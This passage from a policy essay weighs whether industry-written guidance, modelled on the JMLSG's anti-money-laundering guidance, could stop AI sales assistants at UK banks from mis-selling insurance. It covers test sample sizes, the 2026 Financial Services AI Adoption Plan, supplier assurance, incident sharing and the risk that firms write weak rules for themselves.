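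A bank could satisfy the American version with poor criteria, for example by testing only whether the assistant is polite. It would find it harder to satisfy the last version without finding the fault. The assistant that sold cover to the hairdresser never asked about employment, so it would probably have failed within the first few tests.

The figure of 300 comes from the sampling formula used earlier for compliance reviews. If the assistant would sell to one in every 100 ineligible customers, 300 tests have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one such sale. With 50 tests, the chance is 39 per cent. A bank that uses ordinary software to ask the eligibility questions would need far fewer tests, and could record its use of that software as the reason for doing fewer.

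A precise number would also discourage extra testing. If the guidance specifies 300 tests, few firms will run 3,000, even for a product that could lose each customer £10,000. The guidance would have to set higher numbers for more dangerous products or explain how to calculate them.

### What the UK has done since April 2026

The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published on 14 July, agrees with part of Zango's diagnosis. It reports that firms strongly supported the existing approach to regulation but said that guidance was scattered across several sources and that smaller firms found it hard to get help. The plan therefore recommends, as a high priority, clear joint guidance from the regulators on how existing rules apply to common uses of AI, perhaps through a "support hub" that also gives firms access to experts. Zango, however, wants practitioners rather than regulators to write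 the guidance.

Two other recommendations would have industry write the standards, and the Plan rates both as medium priorities. One is a voluntary assurance scheme for AI suppliers. Six banks that buy the same AI assistant may now send its maker six different questionnaires. Under the scheme, an independent assessor would examine the supplier once and issue a certificate, which regulators might accept as evidence of basic checks. Each bank would still be responsible for how it used the product.

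Such a certificate would do little to prevent mis-selling. The Plan lists transparency, cyber security, reliability and data protection as examples of what an assessor might examine. An assistant could pass all four checks and still sell redundancy cover to the self-employed, because that fault depends on the bank's product and its instructions to the assistant.

The other recommendation is a shared record of AI incidents and near misses, with firms' names removed. This could help firms detect faults much sooner. If one bank found that a supplier's update had dropped the question about employment, the other five could check their own assistants the same day instead of waiting for complaints.

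These are recommendations rather than commitments. The Plan asks the industry only to "explore" developing the assurance scheme, possibly with support from an existing group that coordinates firms' operational resilience. It does not commission the broader guide to AI controls that Zango proposed. The Plan's main aim is faster adoption, which Latham & Watkins see as in tension with safe deployment. The FCA's October paper on good and poor practice gives firms some of the examples they asked for, but the regulator wrote it, and it is not a standard.

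International bodies are working on the same problem. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, consulted on sound practices for AI in a document that includes an annex of performance testing examples. In its response, the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body that helped to develop the American framework, argued that firms need a way to turn high-level principles into daily controls. Clement-Jones had made almost the same point in his foreword to Zango's report. The institute was also promoting a product, since it asked the board to cite the institute's own framework.

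### Has the JMLSG's guidance reduced money laundering?

It is hard to tell whether the guidance has improved banks' controls. It has been available to the whole industry for decades, so there is no obvious group of similar British firms that went without it. Parliament also tightened the law several times in those years, and any improvement could be due to the new laws, larger fines or better software.

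Industry guidance cannot prevent every failure. The FCA found that Sonali Bank (UK) and its money laundering reporting officer had failed to maintain proper controls, although the JMLSG had long since explained what such controls should look like. According to Motor Finance Online's *FCA gets tough on money laundering failings*, the bank's internal auditors had warned the officer, who did not pass on their concerns or make clear to senior managers that his team needed more staff. Better guidance would not have solved either problem. But this case does not show how many other banks avoided the same mistakes because they had read the guidance.

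The JMLSG's long life is therefore better evidence that firms find its guidance useful than that it reduces crime. Firms also have a strong reason to follow the guidance, since their staff can go to prison for breaking the regulations it explains. Breaching the Consumer Duty is not in itself a crime, so firms would have less to fear from ignoring a guide to AI.

### Firms writing their own rules

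If the firms that sell financial products also write the guide to selling them safely, they may set the standard at whatever they already do. Willem Wellinghoff of Ecommpay wants firms to design their own compliance, but a critic could fairly reply that someone else should check it. The PPI scandal lends this objection some support, because lenders made about two thirds of all PPI sales while a voluntary industry code was in place.

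Supporters can answer that the people who run these systems know where the systems fail, and that a minister could refuse to approve a weak standard. But the minister's officials may know less about AI than the firms do, and would struggle to recognise that a test of 50 conversations was too small. Consumer groups and the FCA would need to help draft the standard, and the drafters would have to publish their reasons for each number. A standard that gave firms only partial protection would also be safer than a safe harbour, because customers could still get their money back if the standard turned out to be too low.

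Compliance vendors also stand to gain from a shared standard. Zango sells software that could help firms meet one, and many of the firms explaining the American framework sell advice about it. If a bank needed two working days to document each of the 230 controls, the work would take 460 days, or about a year for two people. A small lender might prefer to buy a product that promises to do it.

Vendors' profits do not make the proposal wrong. Fifty firms that each write their own version of the same controls also spend a great deal, much of it on consultants. The standard could limit the problem by letting small firms comply without special software. For example, a firm needs only a list of names and a few afternoons to phone 50 recent buyers and ask whether they are employees.

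### Old guidance and shared mistakes

Ministerial approval of JMLSG guidance is slow. In October 2023, Plenitude Consulting's *JMLSG Approval on Material Published in the Last Twelve Months* reported that the Treasury had approved text dating back to August 2022, a delay of about 14 months. JMLSG later announced approval of one paragraph from July 2023 together with material from September 2024, so that paragraph also waited at least 14 months. A bank that updates its assistant every week would go through about 60 versions in that time.

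The writing itself can be much quicker. The group consulted on its latest changes in June 2026 and had published them by 3 September, according to A&O Shearman's *JMLSG publishes revisions to Part 1 of AML/CFT guidance* (2026). Firms can use a new text without waiting for the minister. Guidance also lasts longer if it describes results. "No ineligible customer should be able to buy" will still make sense when today's models are obsolete, but advice on wording instructions for a particular model may be out of date before the consultation closes.

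A shared standard could also make firms fail together. Suppose six banks use the same supplier's assistant and all follow guidance to test it with well-written questions. If an update causes bad recommendations only when messages contain spelling mistakes, it would pass all six banks' tests and be released. If each bank had designed its own test, one of them might have included misspelled messages and warned the supplier.

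This is a good argument against prescribing a single method, but not against setting a minimum. Without any standard, some banks would test more imaginatively, but others would hardly test. The guidance could require every bank to test with customers who cannot claim, and let each bank decide what those customers type. Banks could then learn from the Plan's incident record what another bank's unusual test had found.

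### PPI sellers did not lack guidance

A more serious objection is that PPI was profitable, and lenders kept selling it after the FSA had told them what they were doing wrong. They did not need guidance to know that a retired customer had no use for unemployment cover. If a bank wants the sales, it can formally follow an AI guide and still choose whichever version of its assistant sells the most.

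Guidance could address some of this by telling firms never to choose between two versions of an assistant based on sales alone, and to report the share of ineligible buyers next to every sales figure. An executive who received such a report each month could not later claim ignorance, and the FCA could more easily show that the executive had failed to take reasonable steps.

But better records raise the chance of discovery without changing how much a firm pays if it is caught. In the earlier bill-cover example, redress alone would deter the bank only if the chance of discovery was above 90 per cent. If the new reports raised that chance from 50 to 80 per cent, mis-selling would still be profitable unless the bank also expected a fine of more than about £3 million.
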